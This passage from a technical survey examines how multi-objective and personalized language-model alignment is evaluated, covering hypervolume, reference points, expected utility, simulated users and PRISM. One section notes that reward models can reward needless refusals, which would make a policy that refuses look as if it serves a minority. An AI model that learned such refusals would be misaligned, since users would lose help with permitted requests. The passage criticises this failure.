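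This is the front of one method, and the true limit of what a language model could achieve may lie further out. Researchers often treat training a separate model for each weighting as the upper bound, since each model has only one trade-off to learn. *Panacea* instead trains a single model and writes the user's weights into small matrices added to each layer. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it produced a better front than eleven separate models did, so the separate models had not reached the limit. The paper suggests that learning one trade-off helped with the others.

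A point on the graph can also mean different things in different papers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, sort 200 prompts into clusters and plot one point for each policy on each cluster. Suppose a policy averages (0.9, 0.9) on a cluster of easy questions and (0.3, 0.3) on an equally large cluster of hard ones. The plotted front would pass through (0.9, 0.9), although a user who asks both kinds of question equally often gets (0.6, 0.6) on average.

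### Computing hypervolume

Computing hypervolume requires a reference point with a low score on each objective. With two objectives, each policy dominates the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume, and the same definition extends to any number of objectives.

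Suppose policies A, B and C have average (helpfulness, harmlessness) rewards of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9). One developer offers users a choice between A and C, and another offers only B. With (0, 0) as the reference point, A's rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and so does C's. The two rectangles overlap in a square of area 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pair has a hypervolume of 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.32. B alone ranks higher, with a hypervolume of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

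With the reference point at (−1, −1), A and C each cover an area of 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28, and their overlap is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The pair now scores 3.12 and B scores 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, so changing the reference point has reversed their order even though the policies are the same.

The reason is that lowering the reference point by t on both objectives adds

t · (highest helpfulness in the set + highest harmlessness in the set) + t²

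to the area. The highest scores add up to 1.8 for the pair and 1.2 for B, so a distant reference point favours the pair. The switch happens early, at about (−0.067, −0.067).

Suppose that for every policy in one set, some policy in another set does at least as well on all objectives. The second set then covers all the area that the first covers, so its hypervolume is at least as high whatever the reference point. The reversal above therefore proves that neither the pair nor B dominates the other. But a higher hypervolume at a single reference point does not prove dominance.

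Hypervolume also does not assume that users add up weighted scores. Adding policy D = (0.5, 0.5) to A and C raises the hypervolume from 0.32 to 0.41, even though D never has the highest weighted score. Hypervolume is therefore useful for users with minimum requirements, whom an average over weightings would miss.

Hypervolume depends on how many weightings a tester tries, because an extra point can increase the area but never reduce it. If a policy steers perfectly between A, B and C, testing it only at the two ends gives a hypervolume of 0.32, and adding the midpoint raises it to 0.48. To save computation, Gu and colleagues tested two of their rival methods at five weightings and the other methods at eleven, which puts those two at a disadvantage.

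Measurement noise can also inflate hypervolume. Suppose all eleven settings of a policy have true scores of (0.6, 0.6), and each measured average has an independent standard error of 0.02. The highest of the eleven measurements on each objective averages about 0.63, and the measured hypervolume is about 0.40 instead of 0.36.

### Choosing the reference point

*Panacea* uses a fixed reference point and defines it only as a point that every evaluated solution dominates. Fixing the point makes results comparable in principle, provided that other researchers use the same coordinates and reward models. But the zero of a reward is arbitrary, so there is no natural choice of reference point.

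For each objective, Lee and colleagues set the reference point at the lowest average reward that any method obtained at any weighting, minus 10% of the range. If someone adds a constant to a reward or changes its units, the reference point moves too, so the ranking of methods stays the same. This is an advantage over worst-case scores, which can change in either case.

The drawback is that each method's score depends on the others in the comparison. If a tester compares only the pair {A, C} with B, the lowest score on each objective is 0.2 and the range is 0.7, so the reference point is (0.13, 0.13). The pair scores 0.10 and B scores 0.22. If the tester adds a third method that scores (0, 0), which nobody would use, the reference point drops to (−0.09, −0.09). The pair then scores 0.49 and B scores 0.48, so their ranking reverses.

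*APEX* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The method trains text-to-image models and adjusts the weights on four objectives during training: legible lettering, human preference, freedom from distortion and aesthetic appeal. The paper computes hypervolume in three ways. The main comparison uses the untrained base model's scores as the reference point and evaluates only the final model, so the hypervolume is the product of the four improvements. A second comparison uses scores from early in training as the reference point and pools ten checkpoints. A third, which compares versions of the method, keeps the early reference point but evaluates scores from training batches.

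APEX had 10.9 times the hypervolume of training with equal fixed weights in the first configuration and 3.2 times in the second. Those two figures also differ in the number of checkpoints, but applying different reference points to the same final scores isolates the effect:

| Reference point | APEX | Equal fixed weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.000045 | 0.0000041 | 10.9 |
| Early training | 0.00089 | 0.00038 | 2.3 |
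| Zero on every objective | 0.385 | 0.358 | 1.08 |

The lead can look like a factor of eleven or a margin of 8%, depending on the reference point used to compute hypervolume. The base model is a defensible reference point for measuring improvement, but a severe one. A model trained only to produce legible lettering had the highest text accuracy, at 0.92 compared with 0.59 for the base model, but its hypervolume was zero because it scored slightly below the base model on distortion (4.06 against 4.07) and aesthetics (5.32 against 5.39).

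### Comparing papers

Three papers report hypervolumes for Rewarded Soups with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. All three used Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters.

| Paper | Rewarded Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|
| *Panacea* | 519.38 | 840.45 |
| Lee and colleagues | 8.79 | 7.72 |
| Gu and colleagues | 0.36 | – |

The same method scores 519, 9 or 0.4 in different papers, so absolute hypervolumes can't be compared across them. Units explain part of the difference. *Panacea* multiplies its reward models' outputs by 5, which alone multiplies an area by 25 if the reference point scales with them, while Gu and colleagues normalize their rewards.

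The better method also differs between the first two rows, although both papers used prompts from BeaverTails. The choice of reference point can't fully explain this, because the order also reverses on average weighted return, which doesn't use one. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, and the two papers used different reward models. Either could be responsible, and we can't tell which from hypervolume.

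Comparisons across different numbers of objectives need similar care. *Panacea* reports tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three to ten chat qualities, such as humour, formality and creativity. The tests measured how well each model predicted example answers with each quality, and did not use reward models. The paper reports that Panacea's advantage over Rewarded Soups grew as objectives were added, reaching an order of magnitude with ten.

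| Objectives | Weightings tested | Rewarded Soups | Panacea | Ratio | Equivalent gain per objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 4 | 56 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 10 | 715 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 | 28% |

The last column converts each hypervolume ratio into an equivalent gain per objective. If a method scores c times as far above the reference point on each of M objectives, its hypervolume is c^M times as large. A twelvefold ratio over ten objectives therefore corresponds to a gain of about 28% on each. Because the paper rounds the smaller hypervolume to 0.01, the true gain could be from 23% to 38%. Panacea was clearly better in all four tests, but most of the growth in the ratio comes from multiplying across more objectives.

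### Inner product, sparsity and spacing

Papers often report three other measures next to hypervolume. The inner product is the weighted return averaged over the tested weightings:

inner product = average over w of [w₁J₁(π_w) + … + w_M J_M(π_w)]

Here π_w is the policy when the tester sets it to weighting w. Adding a constant to a reward changes every method's inner product by the same amount, so the differences between methods don't depend on where the reward's zero is.

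Sparsity and spacing describe how the points spread along the front, and lower values count as better for both. Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring points, divided by the number of objectives. A and B are 0.5 apart, and so are B and C, so the sparsity of all three is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125. For the pair {A, C} it is 0.49. Spacing is the standard deviation of each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. It is 0 for A, B and C because all three distances are equal.

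A policy whose answers don't depend on its steering setting gets a perfect score on both measures, because its points coincide and every distance is zero. When Lee and colleagues tried one pair of summarization objectives, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every weighting, and its front shrank to a single point.

The main results table in *Panacea* shows how unstable the two spread measures can be. It covers harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails for two 7-billion-parameter base models.

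| Base model and method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Sparsity | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, Rewarded Soups | 517 | 11.3 | 7,393 | 330 |
| Llama 1, Panacea | 915 | 14.3 | 2,759 | 207 |
| Llama 2, Rewarded Soups | 519 | 8.6 | 890 | 90 |
| Llama 2, Panacea | 840 | 14.7 | 5,333 | 276 |

Panacea leads on hypervolume and inner product with both base models, but with Llama 2, Rewarded Soups looks much better on sparsity and spacing. A shorter front would produce this pattern because its points are closer together. Sparsity and spacing are therefore useful only for comparing fronts of similar length.

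Hypervolume and inner product can disagree as well. These are Lee and colleagues' results for summarization, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 |

Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest inner product. Its returns ranged from −0.62 at the worst-served weighting to 2.52 at the best, so very good results for some users raised its average. A policy that is excellent on one objective and poor on the other covers a long, thin rectangle with little area, yet it suits a user who cares only about the first objective. Rewards-in-Context, by contrast, reaches nearly 90% of the highest hypervolume but only half the highest inner product. MAESTRO ranks first on hypervolume, but its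 lead of 0.008 over Bone Soups means little because its own results had a standard deviation of 0.11 between runs.

### Expected utility and maximum utility loss

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has two measures that start from users instead of areas. Both assume that each user gets whichever policy in the set suits her best. Expected utility is the average return that users then receive:

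expected utility of S = E over w of [max over π in S of J_w(π)]

Maximum utility loss is maximum regret applied to a set of policies S. It is the most that any user loses by choosing from S instead of a larger reference set S*, which ideally contains the best policy for every weighting. In the example, S* is {A, B, C}. If B is missing, a user with equal weights loses the most, because she gets 0.55 instead of 0.6. If only B is available, users at either extreme get 0.6 instead of 0.9.

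The table applies the measures to the pair and to B alone, with weights on helpfulness spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Measure | {A, C} | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.36 | B |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 3.12 | 2.56 | {A, C} |
| Expected utility | 0.725 | 0.6 | {A, C} |
| Lowest return at any weighting | 0.55 | 0.6 | B |
| Maximum utility loss | 0.05 | 0.3 | {A, C} |

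Each row except the first two corresponds to a question a developer might ask. Expected utility suits a developer who knows roughly how users' weightings are distributed and wants to do well on average. The result depends on that distribution. If the weights on helpfulness are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the pair's expected utility falls to 0.585 and B is better. The lowest return suits a developer who wants a guarantee for every user, and maximum utility loss suits one who wants to know whether another policy is worth adding.

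The hypervolume rows are harder to interpret. The reference point determines how much high scores on single objectives count compared with compromises, but few people could say what (−1, −1) implies about users. Hypervolume makes most sense when the developer knows nothing about users' preferences, not even whether users add up weighted scores. A developer with even rough information about those preferences can learn more from the other measures.

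### Three things that hypervolume leaves out

Hypervolume does not depend on how many users want each part of the front. Adding B to {A, C} raises the hypervolume from 0.32 to 0.48, with (0, 0) as the reference point. But B is the best policy for only a seventh of the range of weights, and users in that range gain at most 0.05 from it. If the weights are uniformly distributed, adding B raises expected utility from 0.725 to 0.729.

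Hypervolume also does not measure whether a user gets the trade-off she asked for. A policy that responds to its setting in reverse, like the one in the earlier example, produces the same three points, A, B and C, as a policy that steers correctly, so both have a hypervolume of 0.48. Their expected utility is also the same, because it is calculated as if the correct point were chosen from the set. The inner product does show the fault, since it is 0.33 for reversed steering and 0.8 for correct steering. Labelling each point on the graph with its weighting would also show it.

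Hypervolume is only as reliable as the reward models used to score the answers. Gu and colleagues checked the text itself, counting an answer as collapsed if it had fewer than five words or repeated a short phrase more than three times. The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives.

| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 7.0% |
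| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 41.9% |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| Separate model per weighting | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 0.355 | 49.7% |

Rewards-in-Context has the second-highest hypervolume, but more than 40% of its answers were collapsed. For example, when a user sent only emojis, the model wrote "I'm happy to help" over and over. The check for collapse is crude, since it also counts a four-word refusal. Even so, a user might well prefer MODPO, which adapts direct preference optimization to several objectives. MODPO had a lower hypervolume but a third as many collapsed answers, and it was one of the two methods tested at only five weightings.

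### Training for hypervolume

Developers can train models directly to maximize hypervolume. Mukherjee and colleagues do this with HaM, a method for cases where users' preferences are unknown or hard to state. It trains several policies together to cover different trade-offs, and users can then choose among them.

For two policies and two objectives, the quantity that training maximises is the area of two overlapping rectangles:

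L₁(π₁)L₂(π₁) + L₁(π₂)L₂(π₂) − min(L₁(π₁), L₁(π₂)) · min(L₂(π₁), L₂(π₂))

The first two terms reward each policy for high scores, and the last pushes the policies apart by penalizing overlap. With more than two policies, the formula adds and subtracts the overlaps of every subset. Five policies have 31 subsets, which is manageable, but 20 have over a million. Mukherjee and colleagues propose estimating the volume by random sampling when there are too many subsets, though they did not need to in their experiments. To save memory, their policies share one model and differ only in the final layer.

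L_j(π) measures how probable the policy makes the example answers in a dataset, weighting each answer by its reward on objective j. The developer chooses a constant z that sets where this measure is zero, so z acts as a reference point. The choice of z can determine which policies training favours. Suppose A, B and C are the only achievable policies and the developer wants two of them. Measured from (0, 0), A and B together cover an area of 0.42, while A and C cover 0.32, so training would choose A and B, and cautious users would get B. Measured from (−1, −1), A and C cover more, at 3.12 compared with 2.92. If weights are spread evenly, A and C are also better for users on average, at 0.725 compared with 0.664.

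A policy adds nothing to the hypervolume if another policy in the set beats it on every objective. Small changes to its scores then leave the hypervolume unchanged, so maximizing hypervolume provides no direct signal for improving it. In HaM, such a policy can still change during training because it shares layers with the others.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested five policies built on OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, which are small and dated by current standards. They compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with separate models trained on fixed weightings by checking whether one method's front dominated another's. For harmlessness and humour, HaM's front dominated both rivals in all three experiments. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both in one experiment and only the separately trained models in another, and no method dominated in the third. Dominance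 is stronger evidence than a higher hypervolume because it doesn't depend on a reference point. But these fronts use one point per policy and prompt cluster, so they partly reflect which prompts were easy.

Reward models scored all the answers, and nobody asked people to choose among the five policies. HaM's advantage for users with unknown preferences depends on whether they can find the policy that suits them. If they can't, their return may be well below the expected utility of the set.

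## Simulated users

A dataset of human choices records what people thought of old answers, but those people are no longer available to judge the answers a newly trained model writes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that researchers therefore use language models as judges. These judges tend to favour majority tastes because their training usually assumes a single ranking of answers for everyone.

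A simulated user is a program that stands in for one person and can judge any answer on demand. Some researchers build these users by combining the scores of several reward models, with different weights for each user. Others ask a language model to play a person who fits a description.

### Mixing reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built a benchmark of 10,402 open-ended prompts for mixtures of reward models to judge. Eight leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each answered every prompt. All eight answers are fairly good, so a preference between them is more likely to be a matter of taste. Ten publicly available reward models, RM₁ to RM₁₀, then scored every answer, and each user's own score is a weighted sum:

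user's score = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + w₂ · RM₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

These weights work like a preference weighting, but they apply to reward models instead of named objectives. Most of the ten models are meant to predict overall quality, so a user's weight of 0.7 on one of them doesn't correspond to a preference we could name.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with the same concentration α for all ten models, and α controls how much users disagree. Take two answers to a prompt, and call a model's score for one minus its score for the other the model's gap. The average gap across users is the same as across the ten models, whatever α is, but the variance shrinks as α grows:

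variance across users = variance across the ten models / (1 + 10α)

For example, suppose six reward models score the first answer one point higher and four score it one point lower. With α close to zero, 60% of users prefer the first answer. The share rises to 75% with α = 1 and 98% with α = 10, so the 40% minority almost disappears even though the reward models are the same.

Zollo and colleagues examined populations of 1,000 users with α set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The table gives the formulas' results for these values and for 0.001, which a later study used.

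| α | Users with over half their weight on one model | Users with over 99% of their weight on one model | Variance across users, relative to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 66% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 13% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 2% | 50% |

Zollo and colleagues found that users at 0.01 clustered tightly around the ten reward models, and they used 0.05 in their main experiments. In those experiments, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a few answers that a user had liked and had it answer a new prompt. The user's own mixture then scored the new answer. Giving the model only liked answers worked better than giving it both liked and disliked ones. When a user's history was unrelated to the new prompt, using examples from similar users in a pool of 10,000 gave a small improvement.

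Compared with the mixtures, 500 prompted personas were much more alike. A single answer won a majority of votes on about half of the prompts among the mixtures, but on close to 90% among the personas. Five or more of the eight answers were some simulated user's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts for the mixtures and 30% for the personas.

This is weaker evidence against persona prompting than it looks, because a single reward model scored the answers for all 500 personas, and that model is also one of the ten in the mixtures. The comparison is therefore between how much ten models differ and how much persona descriptions can change the scores of one of them. The same personas might have disagreed more if a chat model had played them. The count of favourites is also biased towards the mixtures, since 1,000 users have more chances than 500 to pick an unpopular answer.

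To compare their simulated users with real people, Zollo and colleagues had the mixtures answer questions from US opinion surveys. The mixtures' spread of answers matched the public's better than any language model's had in an earlier study, scoring 0.839 where 1 is a perfect match. However, ada, a small early model, scored well above the much more capable text-davinci-003. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on how widely a population's answers are spread, and a high score can't show that any one simulated user resembles a person. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their users are only partly realistic and present the benchmark as a way to test algorithms.

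### How later studies use the mixtures

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats eight of the reward models as individual users, without mixing them. The table compares these with two other sets of users. The P-SOUPS users are synthetic and have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, while the Reddit users are human annotators who compared summaries of posts. Disagreement counts as strong if at least 30% of users differ from the majority.

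| Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with strong disagreement | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| 5 Reddit annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The reward models disagree on more pairs than the annotators do, partly because there are more models than annotators and a pair counts as a disagreement if even one differs from the rest. But usually only one or two models differ. One reward model matches the majority on only 33% of pairs, while every annotator does so on at least 81%. People might differ more on PersonalLLM's open-ended prompts than on summaries, which may leave less room for taste.

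Dong and colleagues add that synthetic users are perfectly consistent, whereas people sometimes change their minds about the same pair. Testers can simulate this by making choices random but more predictable as the score gap grows. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) does this with 300 simulated users at a time, each described by eight numbers. In one of its populations, users vary mostly along two shared directions, so those who care more about one thing also tend to care more about another. A Dirichlet distribution can't produce this pattern, because a higher weight on one model means lower weights on the others on average.

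In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) used PersonalLLM to study whether personalized reward models neglect people with rare preferences. They drew 100 users with α = 0.001 to make the population more lopsided. At that value, 96% of users have more than 99% of their weight on one reward model, so the population is close to ten types of user with about ten copies of each.

Each user supplies 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. Every comparison is between the answers that the user scores highest and lowest out of the eight. Zhao and colleagues then calculate how often the other users agree with each user's choices, and label the 15 users with the least agreement as the minority. Since each reward model has about ten copies, those 15 users may represent only two or three reward models.

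Their method, PAFO, trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to match the right specialist on each comparison, so nobody needs to know a user's group after training. P-RLHF, the method PAFO builds on, learns a separate representation for each user. The table gives the share of test choices each method predicted correctly with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

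| Method | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% |

PAFO correctly predicted 225 of the 300 test choices made by the 15 minority users, compared with 220 for the simpler method of giving minority data extra weight. This difference is well within chance. There is better evidence for the problem than for PAFO as a solution. Another personalized method correctly predicted only 34% of the minority's choices, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have predicted the majority's choice for them.

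The same 100 users also appear in both training and testing, and the same ten reward models label both sets of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their results with people.

### Playing a person

In persona prompting, a language model receives a description of a person and chooses the answer that person would prefer. Some descriptions state the preference, as in "a busy executive who wants concise answers", so the model only has to check which answer fits. Others give only an identity, as in "a retired manager who enjoys gardening", so the model has to infer the preference.

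Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built 1,586 personas of the latter type in four steps:

1. They sampled attributes such as age, income and occupation from individual responses to a large US Census Bureau survey.
2. GPT-4 removed combinations that made no sense, which were about 8.5% of the total.
3. A program added personality scores using published probabilities, and picked values and quirks from a hand-made list.
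4. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle.

One of the resulting personas is a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines who votes Democrat, gardens and talks with her hands. Another is a ten-year-old who likes drawing and is too young to have political views.

The prompts came from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models. Castricato and colleagues dropped very short prompts and those without a question mark, then removed questions that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial, which left 3,868 of 8,011 prompts. They assigned prompts to personas at random so that a tested model couldn't learn to guess a persona's views from a prompt's topic. As a result, personas often judge answers to questions they would be unlikely to ask.

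#### From a profile to a preference

GPT-4 first answered each prompt without seeing the persona, then read the persona, criticized its own answer from that person's point of view, and rewrote it. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers, rather than having the persona choose between existing answers. Each of the 1,586 personas has 200 pairs of original and rewritten answers, for a total of 317,200 pairs, half for training and half for testing. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

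This procedure produces no personas who prefer the generic answer, although many people would presumably be happy with it. For every persona, the rewriting instructions also stated that "the demographic prefers short answers" and required the new version to be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, a reward model could predict every preference in the dataset by picking the shorter answer, without using the persona. Anyone using the dataset should therefore report the accuracy of that rule. The dataset also can't represent people who want long answers, like those in Mao and colleagues' tests of unusual preference directions.

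#### The human check

To check the role-play, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant imagined being the persona and chose the answers that this person would prefer to 10 questions. The researchers then compared the majority choice with GPT-4's, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

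Most kappa values for GPT-4 were between 0.6 and 0.8, which corresponds to agreement on 80% to 90% of questions if two answers are equally likely to be chosen. With only 10 questions per persona, a single different choice changes kappa by 0.2, so the figures for individual personas are rough.

In the check, GPT-4 and the participants drew similar conclusions from the same description, but the participants were also guessing, so a real 73-year-old gardener from the Philippines might disagree with both. A shared stereotype about retired people would also raise kappa.

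#### Scoring a tested model

To score a new model, the benchmark has it answer a question, and a judge model that has read the persona decides whether the answer needs revision to suit that person. Models that didn't receive the persona passed only about 5% of the time, regardless of size. Among those that did receive it, the best results came from first summarizing the parts of the persona relevant to the question.

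These scores measure how well a model uses a user description it is given. A developer who doesn't know her users has no such description, so she would need to infer it from earlier choices, which the training pairs allow. In some of the results, a question also counts as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of passing, the model would score 81%, but a user who reads one answer would be satisfied only 10% of the time.

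#### Which attributes to include

PERSONA describes each person with 33 attributes, but another team might have chosen different ones. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that persona methods lack a principled way to choose attributes and their values. Its method takes the attributes, their values and how the attributes depend on each other from published social science. The method did well at simulating belief in misinformation and attitudes to AI tools, but had mixed results on income redistribution.

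A related question is how much detail a persona needs. *More Is Not More* (2026) describes each of its 20 personas at four levels of detail. Each level keeps all the information from the one below it and adds more, so if a persona's opinions change between levels, the added details are the likely cause.

### What each design can control

With reward-model mixtures, the tester knows each user's exact weights, so she can calculate which of the eight answers is best for a user and how much the user loses by getting another one. She can also add thousands of users with rare weightings, because once the ten models have scored an answer, calculating another user's score takes only ten multiplications and a sum.

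But if all ten reward models in PersonalLLM score one answer above another, so does every user mixed from them. A mixture can still favour an answer that no single model ranks first, just as policy B is best at equal weights but not on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. The ten models may also be less varied than you'd expect of ten models, since three come from the OpenAssistant project and another three from a single developer.

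A reward model's influence on the result may not match its weight, even when the weights are exact. Suppose one reward model's scores differ by 10 points between two answers, and another's differ by 1 point in the opposite direction. A user with a weight of 0.1 on the first model and 0.9 on the second prefers the answer the first model scores higher, because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. As with worst-case scores, it helps to put the reward models' scores on a common scale first.

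A persona such as the retired gardener is easy to picture, and a tester can change one attribute while keeping the rest the same. Castricato and colleagues did this for each attribute and found that none dominated the personas' choices. But nobody knows how much weight the gardener puts on helpfulness or harmlessness, so a tester can't place her on the weight simplex, calculate her regret or check whether the personas cover the simplex's corners. The tester could estimate weights from the persona's choices, but would then have to assume that a weighted sum describes those choices.

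Another weakness of personas is that one language model makes all the judgements. If that model tends to rate bulleted lists highly, for example, all 1,586 personas may share that bias, and averaging over more personas won't remove it.

Dai, Feng and You (2025) used both designs in *PersonalizedRouter* to test a router, a program that decides which of ten language models should answer a query. Their study shows that even a large set of simulated users can vary little in which model they want. In one test, 1,000 users differed only in how they weighted performance against cost, and the weights were so closely spaced that neighbouring users would nearly always want the same model.

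In the other test, GPT-4o wrote 200 user profiles. Three language models played each profile under two sets of instructions, and Dai and colleagues counted the results as 1,200 users. Using several judges is a good way to check whether a result is particular to one model, but six versions of one profile are still six measurements of the same imaginary person. The instructions could also conflict with the profiles, since every judge had to ignore the length of answers, even when playing the busy executive who wants concise ones.

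The router predicted simulated users' favourite answers 60% more often than the best competing method. In a smaller test with 40 recruited people, its lead was 6%. The tests also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, but the larger lead shouldn't be taken as a forecast for real users.

All of these designs also adjust the amount of disagreement. PersonalLLM collects answers on which people should differ, and PERSONA removes uncontroversial questions. The simulator in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* redraws its users and questions if fewer than 5% of test questions produce any disagreement. This makes sense for comparing personalization methods, because personalization can't help when everyone agrees. But the benefit measured in such a test is weak evidence of the benefit in ordinary use, where many questions may have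 an answer that suits everyone. *MatrAIx* (2026) takes a more transparent approach, varying its simulated population according to a declared sampling design while keeping the tested system fixed.

### When the same models train, simulate and judge

A test becomes circular when the model that judges the answers also helped to train the policy or define the simulated users. Any mistake in that model then counts as a user preference, and a policy that has learned the mistake scores higher for it.

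Suppose a useful answer is worth 0.6 to real users and a needless refusal is worth 0.3. Ten reward models score both accurately, except that one gives the refusal 0.8. A simulated user with weight w on the faulty model scores the refusal at 0.3 + 0.5w, and so prefers it when w is above 0.6. With α = 0.001, about a tenth of users do. They look like a minority who like refusals, so a method that learns to refuse their requests will appear to protect a neglected group. A fairness test like PAFO's can't distinguish these users from people with rare but genuine preferences. The example is realistic, since the harmlessness model in Lee and colleagues' study also rewarded needless refusals.

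PERSONA uses GPT-4 to filter the profiles and prompts, write the generic answers, rewrite them for each persona, and play the personas who choose between the two versions. The 96% agreement rate therefore mostly shows that GPT-4 can recognize answers it tailored to a given persona. Castricato and colleagues chose a single model so that differences in ability between models wouldn't affect the preferences and other researchers could reproduce the test. There is no sign that this simply favoured the OpenAI models, since Llama 3 70B beat all of them when each had 16 attempts. But the personas' preferences are still GPT-4's predictions of what people want.

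A test can also share an assumption with the method it evaluates. Bose and colleagues model each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few basic reward functions. They learn those functions from many people's choices, and then need only a few comparisons to estimate a new person's weights. PersonalLLM also simulates each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of reward functions. Good results on these users would show that the method can recover such weights, but not that real people's preferences fit this model. The test includes no users with minimum requirements or cyclic preferences, whom the method might serve badly.

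Using the same reward models to define simulated users and to score an algorithm is harmless for some questions. Measuring how many comparisons an algorithm needs to recover a user's weights, for example, requires users whose true weights are known, and it is correct to score the algorithm with the reward models that define those users. Zollo and colleagues compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose tasks, such as telling 120 breeds of dog apart, were artificial but still led to progress on real ones. The circularity is a problem when a paper claims that real users would be more satisfied.

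Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some models out of training. For example, they could train on some of PersonalLLM's reward models and build test users from the rest, keeping each developer's models on the same side of the split. With personas, one language model could write the answers and an unrelated one could judge them. Neither precaution catches mistakes that all the models share. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that benchmarks built on synthetic personas and model judges may overestimate what systems can do, and calls for real conversations and human judges. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests for the problem by giving GPT-4o the profiles of real participants and comparing its rankings of models with the participants' own.

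## Benchmarks built from the judgements of many people

Testers can check simulated users against real people only if someone has recorded what each person chose. Many preference datasets don't record this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that HH-RLHF has about 170,000 comparisons from 115 annotators, with most of the comparisons coming from 28 people, and that it contains only pooled judgements. A reward model can learn what those annotators liked overall from this dataset, but a tester can't use it to find an annotator whom a model serves badly.

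### What a dataset has to record

To measure robustness across users, a dataset needs to identify each judge, so that a tester can group that person's choices, and to include some background information, so that the tester can compare groups of people. It also needs many judgements from each person, because a model's accuracy on a single comparison can only be 0% or 100%.

Several people also need to judge the same responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, as with worst-group win rates, a tester can't easily tell whether people differ in their tastes or only in what they ask about.

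Finally, the responses have to differ in ways that people disagree about. If someone who is grieving wants religious comfort and all the responses are secular, her choice shows only which secular response she minds least.

### How PRISM recorded individual preferences

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked people's ratings of model responses to a detailed profile of each person. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants first filled in a survey about their backgrounds. They described in their own words their values and how an AI model should behave, then used sliders to rate how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them.

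Each participant then had up to six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each later turn. The resulting dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

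Ratings contain more information than choices. Scores of 80, 65, 65 and 20 give five comparisons and one tie, and they also show that the last response was much worse than the others. But two people who like a response equally may give it different scores, so Kirk and colleagues caution against comparing scores between people.

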